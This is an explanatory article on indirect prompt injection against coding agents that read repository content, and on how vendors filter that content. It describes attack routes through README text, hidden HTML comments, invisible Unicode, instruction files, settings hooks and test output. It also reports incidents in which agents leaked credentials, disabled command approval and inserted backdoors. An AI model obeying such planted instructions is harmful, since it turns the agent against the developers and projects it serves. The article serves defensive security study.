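# The security of coding agents that read untrusted repository content

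## How a coding agent reads a repository

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands in a software project. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenHands and Goose. A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent explores the project, changes files and runs programs until the task looks finished. Earlier coding assistants completed lines of code inside an editor. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 15 to 20 percent of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents to some extent, although most of the products had only appeared in 2025.

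The project is usually stored in a repository, a folder that contains source code, documentation, settings and a history of changes to them. Much of this content may come from people other than the one directing the agent, such as colleagues, outside contributors and developers of libraries that the project uses. Content is untrusted if the person directing the agent neither wrote nor checked it. The agent has to read such content to do its job, but a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only process. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in content that the agent will read, and those instructions change what the agent does. The attacker needs no access to the agent or to the developer's machine.

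### One task, step by step

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls the model outputs and enforces permissions. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The context is all the text the model receives at a given step, including instructions, files and command output.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README. The harness begins the context with general instructions for the particular model, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user, guidance collected from several files, and the current folder. The user's request comes last.

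The model does not have the README yet, so its first response is a tool call, a structured request to run the command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the README's text to the context, and queries the model again. The model may then call a tool to edit a file, read another file, or run tests. This loop continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, and a single user request can take hundreds of rounds. Each query includes the earlier conversation, so a README that the agent read in its second step is still part of the model's input in its fortieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

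A coding agent chooses which files to open as it works. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks the request "fix the failing tests" into six likely steps: run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Every step except the edit involves running or reading something in the project. Beyond the user's four-word request, most of what the model works from comes from the project, including what it uses to choose its next command.

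That command runs with the user's privileges, so within the permissions the harness enforces, Claude Code can do anything its user could do from the command line. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls this a confused-deputy problem, an old computer security term for a program that has more authority than the person who manages to steer it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

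Harnesses label what they pass to the model. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Special markers open and close each message, and a small program converts the whole conversation into one list of integers called tokens, each of which stands for a marker or a fragment of text. When instructions conflict, the model should rank the roles in the order above, with tool output last. The text of any file the agent opens arrives as tool output, so under this ranking a sentence in a README should never override the user's instructions.

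But the model learns this ranking in training, and no program enforces it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database cannot interpret the data as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that no equivalent exists for a language model, which only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. On this view, prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection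 has.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how much role tags matter inside models. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then tagged text in the style of a user's message as tool output, the classifiers gave it only about a 10 to 20 percent probability of being tool output and mostly classified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the planted instruction) rose from 2 percent where this confusion of roles inside the model was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

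Models do resist some attacks. In another of their tests, a plain command planted in a web page succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts against every model but one, and in 26 percent against the remaining model. Ye and colleagues suspect that models get such results because they have memorised familiar attacks. If so, a good score on old attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

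### Three ways a file can act

The model reads some text, such as source comments, READMEs and documentation pages, because the task leads to it. This text enters the context as a tool result, and whether a planted instruction in it has any effect depends on the model.

An instruction file is a repository file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads as guidance for the agent without a request from the model. Projects use these files for build commands and coding conventions. GitHub searches by Robbes and colleagues on 20 October 2025 returned about 37,500 files named AGENTS.md and 110,000 named CLAUDE.md.

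The route by which a file reaches the model matters because some message roles carry more authority than others. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, and Codex also puts its collected guidance under the user role. A stranger's instruction file can therefore arrive under the same role as the developer's own request, well above the rank of a file that the agent merely opened. Anthropic's documentation describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that the model tries to follow them but may fail to.

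When the agent reads a file in a subfolder, Claude Code also loads any CLAUDE.md in that subfolder, so a library copied into the project can add its own instructions. An instruction file can import other files, so an ordinary README can become part of the agent's instructions.

Bouras and colleagues planted the same instruction in five places and ran each version 15 times. The cooperating agents all shared one set of permissions, which the researchers had fitted to the task. The unwanted action went through in 11 runs with the instruction in AGENTS.md, 7 each with it in the README and in a skill file (reusable instructions for a recurring job), and 4 each with it in a source comment and in test output. This order is what one would expect if agents give more weight to text that is loaded automatically. But the experiment used only one model and five small Python repairs, and moving the instruction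 also changed which agent read it first, so the results are only suggestive.

The harness, or another program, acts on a project configuration file directly, without involving the model. Claude Code's settings file, for example, can contain hooks, which are shell commands that the harness runs at fixed moments such as the start of a session or the end of an edit. Anthropic recommends hooks for actions that must always happen because they don't depend on the model to run them. This also makes a hostile settings file dangerous, because its hooks would run even if the model resisted every prompt injection.

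*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a flaw that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. A repository's settings file could make Claude Code run shell commands at start-up, before showing the dialog that asks whether the user trusts the folder. Anthropic has since patched the flaw. The attack did not depend on a language model misreading anything, so it was not strictly prompt injection.

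An attack can also combine these routes, using text the model reads to change configuration that a program then applies. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes an attack on GitHub Copilot in which text hidden in source files led the assistant to modify the editor's settings file so that terminal commands no longer needed the user's approval. According to Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly.

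### Who writes the text and whose agent reads it

Bouras and colleagues classify a session's inputs by source. They trust the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. They treat everything from the repository or from a command's output as untrusted, even a README written by the user's coworker. This rule is stricter than most developers would apply to a project they know well, but a program can apply it without judging anyone's intentions.

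An attacker needs little access to plant text that a coding agent will read. The weakest attacker Maloyan and Namiot consider can only post in places open to outsiders, such as issues (bug reports and requests on a project's page), pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a maintainer's decision) and published documentation. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) assumes a stronger attacker who gets a change into the repository through a pull request or a contributor's stolen account, but who knows nothing about the victims or their machines. The planted text affects anyone who clones or updates the project and then runs an agent in it before anyone notices the text.

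| Where the text sits | Who can write it | Whose agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | Contributors whose changes the maintainers accept, and anyone who takes over a contributor's account | The agent of anyone who clones, updates or receives the project, if the task leads there |
| Source comments | The same people | The same agents, when they open the file |
| Vendored dependencies (libraries copied into the project) | The library's own contributors, and whoever made the copy | The agent of anyone working on any project that contains the copy |
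| Test output and other command output | Authors of the tests and of all code that the tests run, and any outside service whose replies they print | The agent that runs the command |
| Issues | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | A maintainer's agent that handles the issue, including one that runs automatically |
| Pull requests | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | The reviewer's agent; once a maintainer merges the change, the agent of everyone who updates |
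| Instruction files | Anyone who can change the repository | The agent of anyone who starts work in the folder, with no request from the model |
| Project configuration files | Anyone who can change the repository | Possibly none: the harness or another program acts on the file on the machine of whoever opens the folder |

Issues and pull requests differ from other repository content because an agent can read their text before any maintainer has accepted it. When a maintainer asks an agent to assess a stranger's pull request, the assessment itself exposes the agent to the stranger's text.

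Test output is easier to overlook because it isn't in any file until a program prints it, so a developer who reads the repository beforehand may not see it in any recognisable form. Bouras and colleagues sketch a case in which test data from a compromised dependency produces what looks like a routine build system notice, with an instruction to replace a signing key. The agent that ran the tests cannot distinguish this from a genuine notice. If it complies, the attacker can forge login tokens, and the change looks like an ordinary edit to a source file.

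### A client's project as an archive

Suppose a client sends a contractor a software project as a compressed archive. The contractor unpacks it, starts a coding agent in the folder and asks it to fix the failing tests. The project works, more or less, and most of it is what it appears to be. It also contains six items that deserve suspicion:

- **A visible sentence in the README.** It stands among the installation notes and addresses AI tools. Anyone who reads the page can see it.
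- **An HTML comment in the README.** A browser or document viewer leaves it out of the rendered page, while the file's raw text still contains it.
- **Invisible Unicode characters in a documentation page.** These are valid characters that fonts draw as nothing, so the line may look empty even in an editor. The model can still receive them as tokens.
- **A comment in a vendored library.** The client did not write it and may never have opened the file.
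- **An AGENTS.md in the top folder.** Most of it gives sensible build instructions. One line serves somebody else's purpose.
- **A settings file that names a program to run.** The harness is to start this program when a session begins.

A person viewing the rendered README does not see the HTML comment or the invisible characters, but the model receives both. A filter can detect or delete either one before the model reads the file. The visible sentence is much harder for a filter to detect because it uses the same ordinary words as the rest of the README.

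The six items can take effect at different times. The settings file and AGENTS.md can take effect as the session starts, except for anything the harness holds back until the contractor has accepted the folder. The README's two items enter the context if the agent opens the README, which it may well do to find out how to run the tests. The agent may never open the documentation page. It will probably see the library comment only if an error message points into the library's code. It would then read the comment in the middle of a repair, as one more piece of source text that seems relevant to the bug.

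## What filtering file content can mean

People use "filtering" for at least five operations that a program can perform on the client's files before the model reads them. Excluding keeps whole files away from the agent, and stripping deletes parts of a file. Replacing swaps the text for another model's version of it. Screening looks for signs of an attack, and labelling marks where the text came from. Developers learn little from hearing that an agent "filters untrusted content" unless they know which of these it does.

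### Five operations on content

To exclude files, the user lists names and patterns, much as a `.gitignore` file lists what Git should leave untracked. Docker's *Ignoring files* describes a strict version in which listed files disappear from directory listings and searches, and the agent's file tools cannot read or change them. The harness finds a file's real location before checking the list, so an indirect path does not bypass it. Exclusion is deterministic, meaning that a fixed rule decides the outcome, so the user can work out in advance what will get through. The agent loses everything useful in the excluded file, and all other files stay as they were. The list also restricts only the tools that check it. Docker warns that an agent with a shell can still print an excluded file with an ordinary command. Cursor's *Ignore files* gives the same warning about terminal commands and about external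 tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

Stripping deletes some of the text and passes on the rest. It usually targets HTML comments and invisible characters, which a short program can find by their form alone, and leaves visible text in place. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives code that removes Unicode tag characters, an invisible set that can spell out a whole English message. This filtering is also deterministic, but it is easy to get wrong. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and a filter that runs only once can delete a complete character from the middle of a sequence and leave two stray halves that join into a new one. AWS's code repeats the removal until nothing changes. A minor side effect is that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters, turn into plain black flags.

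Some researchers have extended stripping to visible text. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules to remove forged role headers and to substitute a placeholder for any part of a tool's output that addresses the agent about its task. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained model to identify which tokens belong to instructions aimed at an AI system, and deletes only those tokens. This method can catch phrasings that no rule covers, but the user can no longer predict what it will delete.

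Replacement uses a second model to read the content and write a new version for the agent. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), that model receives the user's task and a tool's output, and returns a cleaned output in the same format. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses a more drastic prompt, which limits the new version to factual data relevant to the user's request. Replacement can remove a visible instruction whatever its wording. It can also drop a detail the agent needs, it requires another model call, and its result is not deterministic. The second model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to mislead that model first.

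A summary is also a poor substitute for source code, because an agent needs the exact text of a line to repair it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, instructs its paraphrasing model to preserve all code blocks, file paths and structured data exactly. The agent can then still work on the code, but any instruction inside a code block also reaches it unchanged.

Screening checks whether text looks like an injection, without changing the text. If the text is flagged, the harness can block it, which also keeps any useful content from the agent, or pass it all on with a warning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that takes the second approach, scanning file reads, web pages and command output on their way into the context. The model still receives the whole attack along with the warning. If the screen misses an attack, the model gets no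 warning, while a false alarm blocks a harmless file or makes the model needlessly suspicious of it. Screening is deterministic if it matches fixed phrases, but not if it uses a model.

Labelling marks untrusted text without removing any of it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this, each paired with a system prompt instruction never to obey the marked text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted passage. Datamarking replaces every space in the passage with a special character. Encoding converts the passage into a format such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a variant that inserts a special token every eight characters into a stranger's email. The system does not need to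 judge the email's content, because the source of the text is known.

A program can apply the marks deterministically, but the model may ignore them. An attacker who learns the delimiters can write fake ones. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that datamarking suits prose better than code, and in a language like Python the spaces are part of the program. Encoding preserves the code exactly, but the weaker models in their tests made mistakes when decoding. The tool role in OpenAI's message format is also a label that the model may ignore.

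### Filters with a different purpose

Controls on actions apply later, when the model has read the text and asks to do something. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates input checks, which run before content enters the context, from tool allowlists and human approval, which apply before an action takes effect. Anthropic's auto mode has both kinds of control, the probe on inputs and a classifier that judges the riskier actions before the harness carries them out. Anthropic also describes stripping tool outputs, but it strips them only from what the classifier sees, so that planted text cannot sway the classifier's judgement. The agent still reads them in full. Even if a control on actions prevents the damage, the user's task may go undone, because a model that has read an injection can keep working for the attacker, as *SPILLWAY* points out.

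Unlike injection filters, privacy filters protect the content from the model or its provider. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists "content filters", "word filters" and "sensitive information filters" among the safeguards in one product. A program that redacts passwords and customer names doesn't remove malicious instructions beside them. An injection filter may even need to preserve private data. The cleaning model in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, for example, is explicitly instructed to leave personal and sensitive information in place.

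Ignore lists are mostly privacy filters. Docker recommends using its list to exclude secrets, and Cursor recommends also excluding large generated files and third-party code. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) presents exclusion as a way to protect sensitive code. A user can also add a suspicious folder to such a list, but must first notice that it is suspicious.

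### The client's archive under each operation

The table covers the six items in the contractor's archive. It assumes the ignore list names only the vendored library's folder, since the contractor needs the rest. Stripping removes HTML comments and invisible characters outside code blocks. The other three operations apply to all text that enters the context.

| Item | Excluding | Stripping | Replacing | Screening | Labelling |
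|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sentence in the README | Survives | Survives | May survive in other words | Survives unless the screen blocks it | Survives with a mark |
| HTML comment in the README | Survives | Removed | May survive in other words | Survives unless the screen blocks it | Survives with a mark |
| Invisible characters in a documentation page | Survive | Removed | May survive, decoded into plain words | Survive unless the screen blocks them; a fixed rule can find them | Survive with a mark |
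| Comment in the vendored library | Removed from the file tools, but a shell command can still print it | Survives | Survives if the second model copies code exactly | Survives unless the screen blocks it | Survives with a mark |
| Hostile line in AGENTS.md | Survives | Survives | May survive, since it resembles the lines around it | Survives unless the screen blocks it | Survives; a mark that forbids obedience disables the whole file |
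| Settings file that names a program | Still takes effect | Still takes effect | Still takes effect | Still takes effect | Still takes effect |

Every cell in the bottom row is the same because all five operations change what the model reads, and the harness acts on the settings file without involving the model. If a contractor put that file on the ignore list, it would be hidden from the agent, but the harness would still act on it.

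Stripping is the only operation that removes anything here both completely and predictably, and it removes two of the six items. Even if the contractor combined operations, what happens to the README's visible sentence and the line in AGENTS.md would still depend on the judgement of the screening model, the rewriting model or the agent.

Exclusion works fairly well for the vendored library, which the contractor has no plans to edit. But if a failing test points into the library, the file tool will refuse to open the source, and the agent may well print it from the command line instead.

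### Why code is harder to clean than a web page

A repository has no equivalent of the scripts, comments and markup that can be removed from a web page without losing any of the article. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) names four places where an attacker can put text that influences a model but does little in the running program: comments, strings, identifiers (the names of variables and functions) and decoy code that the program hardly uses. Programmers put useful information in the first three. A comment may explain why an odd-looking line has to stay, and a string may be the error message that the user wants corrected.

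CodeSentinel parses the code into a syntax tree and checks each comment, string, name or suspicious block separately. It first looks for known phrases and structural oddities, then uses a small local model to find text that is statistically out of place. Finally, it neutralises each suspect piece and measures how much the small model's prediction changes, since an innocent comment should not affect the answer much. The coding model then receives a cleaned copy of the code, and the repository stays unchanged. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that cleaning always preserves the code's meaning. Even when there was nothing to find, cleaning lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 6.23 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

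A cleaned copy creates a further problem for an agent that edits files, because the text it read doesn't match the text on disk. If the agent tries to replace a line that the filter altered, the edit may fail. If it rewrites the file from the copy, it deletes the comments that the filter removed from the original file as well.

Hidden text is often useful too. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) scanned the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub and found hidden text in 102,355 of them. Only 107 contained hidden text aimed at AI agents. Much of the rest was notes to human editors, tags for documentation generators, and notices that a file is generated and shouldn't be edited by hand. If a filter removes such a notice, an agent may edit the file, and the next build will overwrite its changes.

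Instruction files are even harder to filter because they exist to tell the agent what to do. Anthropic advises users to write concrete instructions in CLAUDE.md and gives "Run `npm test` before committing" as a good example. This has the form of an order to an AI system to run a program, which is what an injection filter looks for. The filter would have to determine whether the order is good for this project. *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, shows that one line in the instruction file was enough to make Copilot add backdoor code to its answer.

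Some indirect evidence suggests that models are poor judges of such files. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers with access to the full repository found between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of the valid concerns that people had raised about instruction files. Those concerns included unjustified, trivial and outdated instructions, so the result does not measure how well a model would spot an attack. But the reviewers did best at finding outdated instructions, which they could check against the repository, and missed concerns that depended on the developers' unwritten background knowledge. Judging whether an unusual build command is legitimate often requires that kind of knowledge.

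Code about security also quotes attacks for good reasons. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they excluded text by repository owners and output from AI review tools, 123 matches remained, and 116 of these were false alarms. Many were ordinary English that happened to match. Another 29 came from vulnerability reports and security discussions, and 12 from tests of programs that detect or remove injections. If a filter deleted the attack strings from such a test, the agent would see a test that no longer checked anything.

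### Hidden and visible instructions

In July 2026, somebody opened an issue on the project page of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. To a maintainer, it looked like a bug report about API keys with special characters. Its raw text also contained an HTML comment, hidden on the rendered page, that told the agent that checks new issues for duplicates to copy an access token somewhere it could leak. Nakibly and Babo, who found the issue, observe that the maintainer and the agent "read two different documents".

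Stripping hidden text from a file makes what the model reads match what a person sees. GitHub gives this as a principle for its hosted agents, and it tries to remove invisible or masked text so that only what maintainers can see reaches the agent. Another approach is to show the hidden text to the person. According to Embrace The Red, GitHub's web pages have highlighted invisible Unicode characters since May 2025.

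Whether text counts as hidden depends on how a person views it. The contractor who opens the README in a plain text editor sees the HTML comment but probably still misses the invisible characters. Styling rules can hide a passage on a package registry's page, while GitHub removes the styling and shows the passage. GitHub also shows an HTML comment inside a code block, so a filter that deleted it would hide text from the model that the person can read. Filtering can also depend on how the agent loads the file. Claude Code removes most HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md that it loads automatically, which Anthropic presents as a way to save tokens, but the comments remain when the agent opens the same file with its reading tool.

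Removing hidden text does not stop an attack that uses visible instructions. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted visible requests for private files in real READMEs, or in documents the READMEs linked to. They worded the requests as ordinary documentation, such as a backup tip, a favour to the team or a company policy. None of the 15 people in their user study noticed anything suspicious. Removing hidden text gives a person the chance to catch an attack, but this small study suggests that people may seldom do so when the attack reads like ordinary documentation.

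Hidden instructions are still worth removing. As long as a visible instruction stays in a file, any contributor or user who reads the file could notice it. Attackers avoid that risk by hiding the instruction.

### Filtering by author or by format

The stripping described so far deletes text because of its format, for example because it is a comment. Nakibly and Babo argue that format is the wrong criterion. In about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, they confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text aimed at AI agents, and only 43 were attacks. Two thirds were messages from projects to their own agents, such as a claim on a task so that a second agent would leave it alone. Others were project rules. The OpenHands projects, for example, use a hidden line in their pull request form to keep agents out of the section that a human has to fill in. Filtering by format would delete these messages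 and rules along with the attacks. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, which would strip what outsiders write and keep what the project's members and bots write.

Filtering text by who posted it is feasible for issues and comments because GitHub records which account posted them and what rights that account has in the project. GitHub's Copilot coding agent reads only issue comments from users with write access to the repository. But the account that posts a text has not always written it. When a contributor opens a pull request, GitHub copies the project's template into it under the contributor's name, and 60 percent of the items that Nakibly and Babo's classifiers had confirmed contained only template text. In another project, a game bot filed its users' feature requests as issues under its own name, including one that asked for a hidden backdoor.

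Files in a repository carry much weaker evidence of who wrote them. Git records whatever name and email address the person committing has configured, so anyone can commit under a colleague's name. Some projects sign commits cryptographically, which ties each signed commit to a key, but the signer may have pasted the text from anywhere. For a vendored library, the history names whoever copied it into the project and may not name the library's authors. For a generated file, it names whoever ran the generator, although the text may come from comments in a dependency. If the client exported the project without its Git history, the contractor has no record of authorship.

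A program can therefore truthfully label a passage "from a file in this repository", because it opened the file, but it usually cannot identify who wrote the passage. Knowing the author would be of little help to the contractor anyway, because everyone who worked on the client's project is an outsider. Removing all outsiders' text would leave nothing to work on, and trusting the project's own members would mean trusting the people whose files are in question. Nakibly and Babo found a README in which the project's lead developer had put a hidden comment telling visiting AI models to buy the project's cryptocurrency tokens.

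## Which coding agents filter what they read

The filters that vendors document mostly cover GitHub issues and comments. GitHub and Anthropic both strip hidden text from these before certain agents receive them. Claude Code in auto mode is the only agent compared here with a documented check on the ordinary files it opens, and that check adds a warning without removing anything.

The evidence comes from vendors' documentation and outside researchers' reports, and varies in strength. "Documented" means the vendor describes the filter. "Not documented" means the vendor lists its safeguards without mentioning a filter, so one may still exist. "Documented as absent" means the vendor says there is no filter. No entry below relies on source code showing what happens to a file before the model receives it. Vendors change these products often, so each finding includes a date.

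### GitHub Copilot cloud agent

Copilot cloud agent, formerly Copilot coding agent, runs on GitHub's servers. When a maintainer assigns it an issue, it uses the issue's text as its task description, writes code on a new branch, and opens a pull request.

In *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot cloud agent* (April 2026), GitHub describes two filters. The first strips hidden characters from what users write, so if somebody commenting on an issue or a pull request hides a message inside an HTML comment, the agent does not receive that message. The second never shows the agent comments from users without write access, regardless of their content.

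The author filter does not cover the issue itself. A maintainer can assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote, and the agent must read the description to know what to do. GitHub relies on the maintainer, who has presumably read the issue before assigning it.

GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents (July 2026) gives the hidden-text filter the same scope, "comments or issue contents". Neither document mentions READMEs, source files or command output. GitHub had stated a more general principle of removing invisible text under the agent's old name. It included repository files among the things that prompt its agents, and described showing which files the context came from. The filter may therefore cover some files, but the product documentation does not include them. The cloud agent can also take in information from Slack, Jira and other outside services, and GitHub does not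 document removing hidden text from that information either.

The security company Trail of Bits tested the filter in 2025. Its *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* reports that the filter removed HTML comments but only part of another kind of markup that GitHub's page also doesn't display, so the text inside that markup reached the agent. The researchers exploited this gap in a demonstration project of their own. They opened an issue that looked to a maintainer like a polite request for Spanish and French translations. The agent's pull request added the translations, and it also put a backdoor in a list of dependency addresses that programmers rarely review.

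The filter checked only particular places where text could be hidden, and it missed at least one on GitHub's page. A filter that passed on only what the page displays would not need a list of hiding places. In the same test, Trail of Bits also defeated the tags that the harness used to mark the issue's title and description, by putting forged tags inside the issue. The agent could not distinguish them from the real ones.

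The filter stopped HTML comments in 2025 but apparently let them through in 2026. That April, security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack named Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it made three agents on GitHub expose credentials. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review followed instructions in a pull request title, and Google's Gemini CLI Action followed instructions in an issue and its comments. For Copilot, the researchers hid the instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, which somebody then had to assign to the agent.

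This result conflicts with GitHub's documentation from the same month, and the published reports do not explain why. One guess is that GitHub changed the filter after 2025. Another is that the agent fetched the issue again with a tool that has no filter.

GitHub confirmed the finding, paid the researchers $500 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. GitHub's reply, which Guan quotes in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), referred to the ability of the agent's commands to read credentials held by other processes, not to hidden text. GitHub was exploring ways to restrict this access further. Neither report mentions a change to the stripping. The other two vendors also left their agents' input unchanged. SecurityWeek reported that Google added warnings to its agent's system prompt and that Anthropic removed one command from its agent.

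Filtering what an agent reads matters partly because few people delete malicious text from the source. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo rechecked the 43 attacks from their survey of issues, pull requests and comments, and found 34 still online with the hidden text intact. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue does not remove its text. Only one of the attacked projects had deleted the item.

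### Other products called Copilot

GitHub documents the hidden-text filter for only one of the several products that share the Copilot name. GitHub says Copilot CLI, which runs in a developer's terminal, limits which folders the agent can reach and asks the user before changing files or running risky commands. GitHub lists no filter on what the agent reads. The Copilot desktop app builds on the CLI and inherits its safeguards.

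The Copilot SDK, a library for building agents, lets developers run their own code before and after each tool call. GitHub suggests content filtering as one use for this, so developers who want a filter have to write it themselves. The term "content filtering" is ambiguous in GitHub's card, where the glossary defines it as scanning prompts and responses for harmful, offensive or insecure content and does not mention planted instructions.

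Copilot code review reads the changed code and the pull request's title and description, and GitHub's card lists no safeguards for it. Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden comments that asked an AI reviewer to write its review in Japanese, and all but one were addressed to Copilot. The people who wrote them evidently expected Copilot to receive HTML comments. This is only weak evidence that it does, though people would probably have stopped making these requests if they never worked.

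Two earlier incidents also involved Copilot products other than the cloud agent. In October 2025, SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* described how Omer Mayraz of Legit Security used hidden comments to control Copilot Chat's answers and extract keys from private repositories. In February 2026, The Hacker News reported that hidden instructions in an issue could take control of Copilot inside Codespaces, GitHub's hosted development environments. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, has since patched the Codespaces flaw. Developers who read that "Copilot removes hidden text" should therefore check which Copilot product is meant.

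### Claude Code

Claude Code usually runs on the developer's own machine, where it mostly reads files and command output. In auto mode, it uses an input probe alongside a classifier that judges risky actions. According to Anthropic, when the model requests a README, the harness opens the file without running the classifier, because reading changes nothing, and the probe then scans the text on Anthropic's servers. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the model receives a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

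The probe also scans command output and the responses of external tools, which is useful because an agent can read the same file in many ways. If the contractor's agent prints the vendored library's source from the command line, where an ignore list does not apply, the probe still scans it. When the agent delegates part of the job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context, the probe also scans what the subagent reads. A further check reviews the subagent's actions before its results go back. If that check finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but still passes them on.

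Anthropic publishes error rates for the action classifier but none for the probe alone, and does not explain how the probe detects attacks. The probe runs on a server, so users cannot examine it in the program they install. The harness applies edits inside the project folder without running the classifier, on the grounds that people can review them through version control. If an attacker plants a comment with instructions to make a subtle change to the project's source code, the probe may be the only automatic check before the agent makes the edit.

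By November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's security documentation for Claude Code. Users can switch to manual mode, in which the agent asks before it edits files or runs most commands. Anthropic describes the probe as a layer of auto mode, and its security documentation does not list the probe among the safeguards for either mode, so no screening of file content is documented for manual mode. A developer who switches to manual mode out of caution may lose the probe along with the classifier. The documentation does list "command injection detection" for manual mode, but this checks the commands the agent proposes to run, not the text it reads.

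Claude Code treats web pages differently in both modes. For most fetches, its web tool has a separate model call read the page and gives the agent that call's answer instead of the raw text. This is a form of replacement, so much of what an attacker wrote on the page never reaches the agent. If the agent downloads a page with an ordinary command such as `curl`, the page arrives as command output, without this protection. In manual mode, the harness asks the user before running such a command, unless the user has already allowed it.

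The agent usually receives another model's account of the client's documentation when it is on a website, but if the client has put the same page in the project folder, the agent reads the file itself and receives every character, including any invisible ones.

When Claude Code automatically loads a CLAUDE.md file, it strips only some of the HTML comments. *Claude internals*, a website that compares claims about the program with Anthropic's documentation, quotes the rule as covering "block-level" comments, which are separate blocks rather than part of a line. The rule's example is a maintainer's note.

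### The Claude Code GitHub Action

A GitHub Action is a program that runs on a hosted machine, called a runner, when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening a pull request. Anthropic's Claude Code Action starts Claude Code on the runner. As Microsoft (2026) explains, the agent can read a pull request's title, description, comments and changed code, while the runner may hold access tokens, cloud credentials and keys for publishing packages. A stranger's text can therefore end up on the same machine as the project's secrets.

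Anthropic filters this text more thoroughly than it documents for Claude Code on a developer's machine. In the Action's *Security* document (June 2026), it lists five things that the Action strips:

- HTML comments
- invisible characters
- the alternative text of images, which browsers normally show only if the image fails to load
- hidden HTML attributes, which are settings inside a tag that the page does not display
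- HTML entities, which are codes that stand for single characters

The list is longer than the one GitHub gives for Copilot, and it includes the kind of markup Trail of Bits examined when looking for ways around Copilot's filter. But the filter would also remove useful text. Alternative text may be the only written description of a screenshot in a bug report, and some hidden comments are legitimate, such as the full implementation plan for an AI agent that Nakibly and Babo found in a pull request to pandas-stubs, a Python project.

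Anthropic warns that "new bypass techniques may emerge" and recommends reviewing the raw text of all outside contributions before Claude processes it. By default, only users with write access can start the Action, so there is normally someone who could review the text first. Projects can remove that requirement so that the agent handles every new issue automatically. Anthropic marks this option as risky, and with it on, the agent may well read a stranger's issue before any person does.

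The Action also has an optional author filter. A project can list users whose comments Claude may receive and users whose comments it should not, and the exclusion list takes priority if a user is on both. In January 2026, *Security* mentioned stripping but not these lists. By June, Anthropic was documenting both. GitHub applies its author filter to Copilot cloud agent automatically, while users of Anthropic's Action have to set theirs up.

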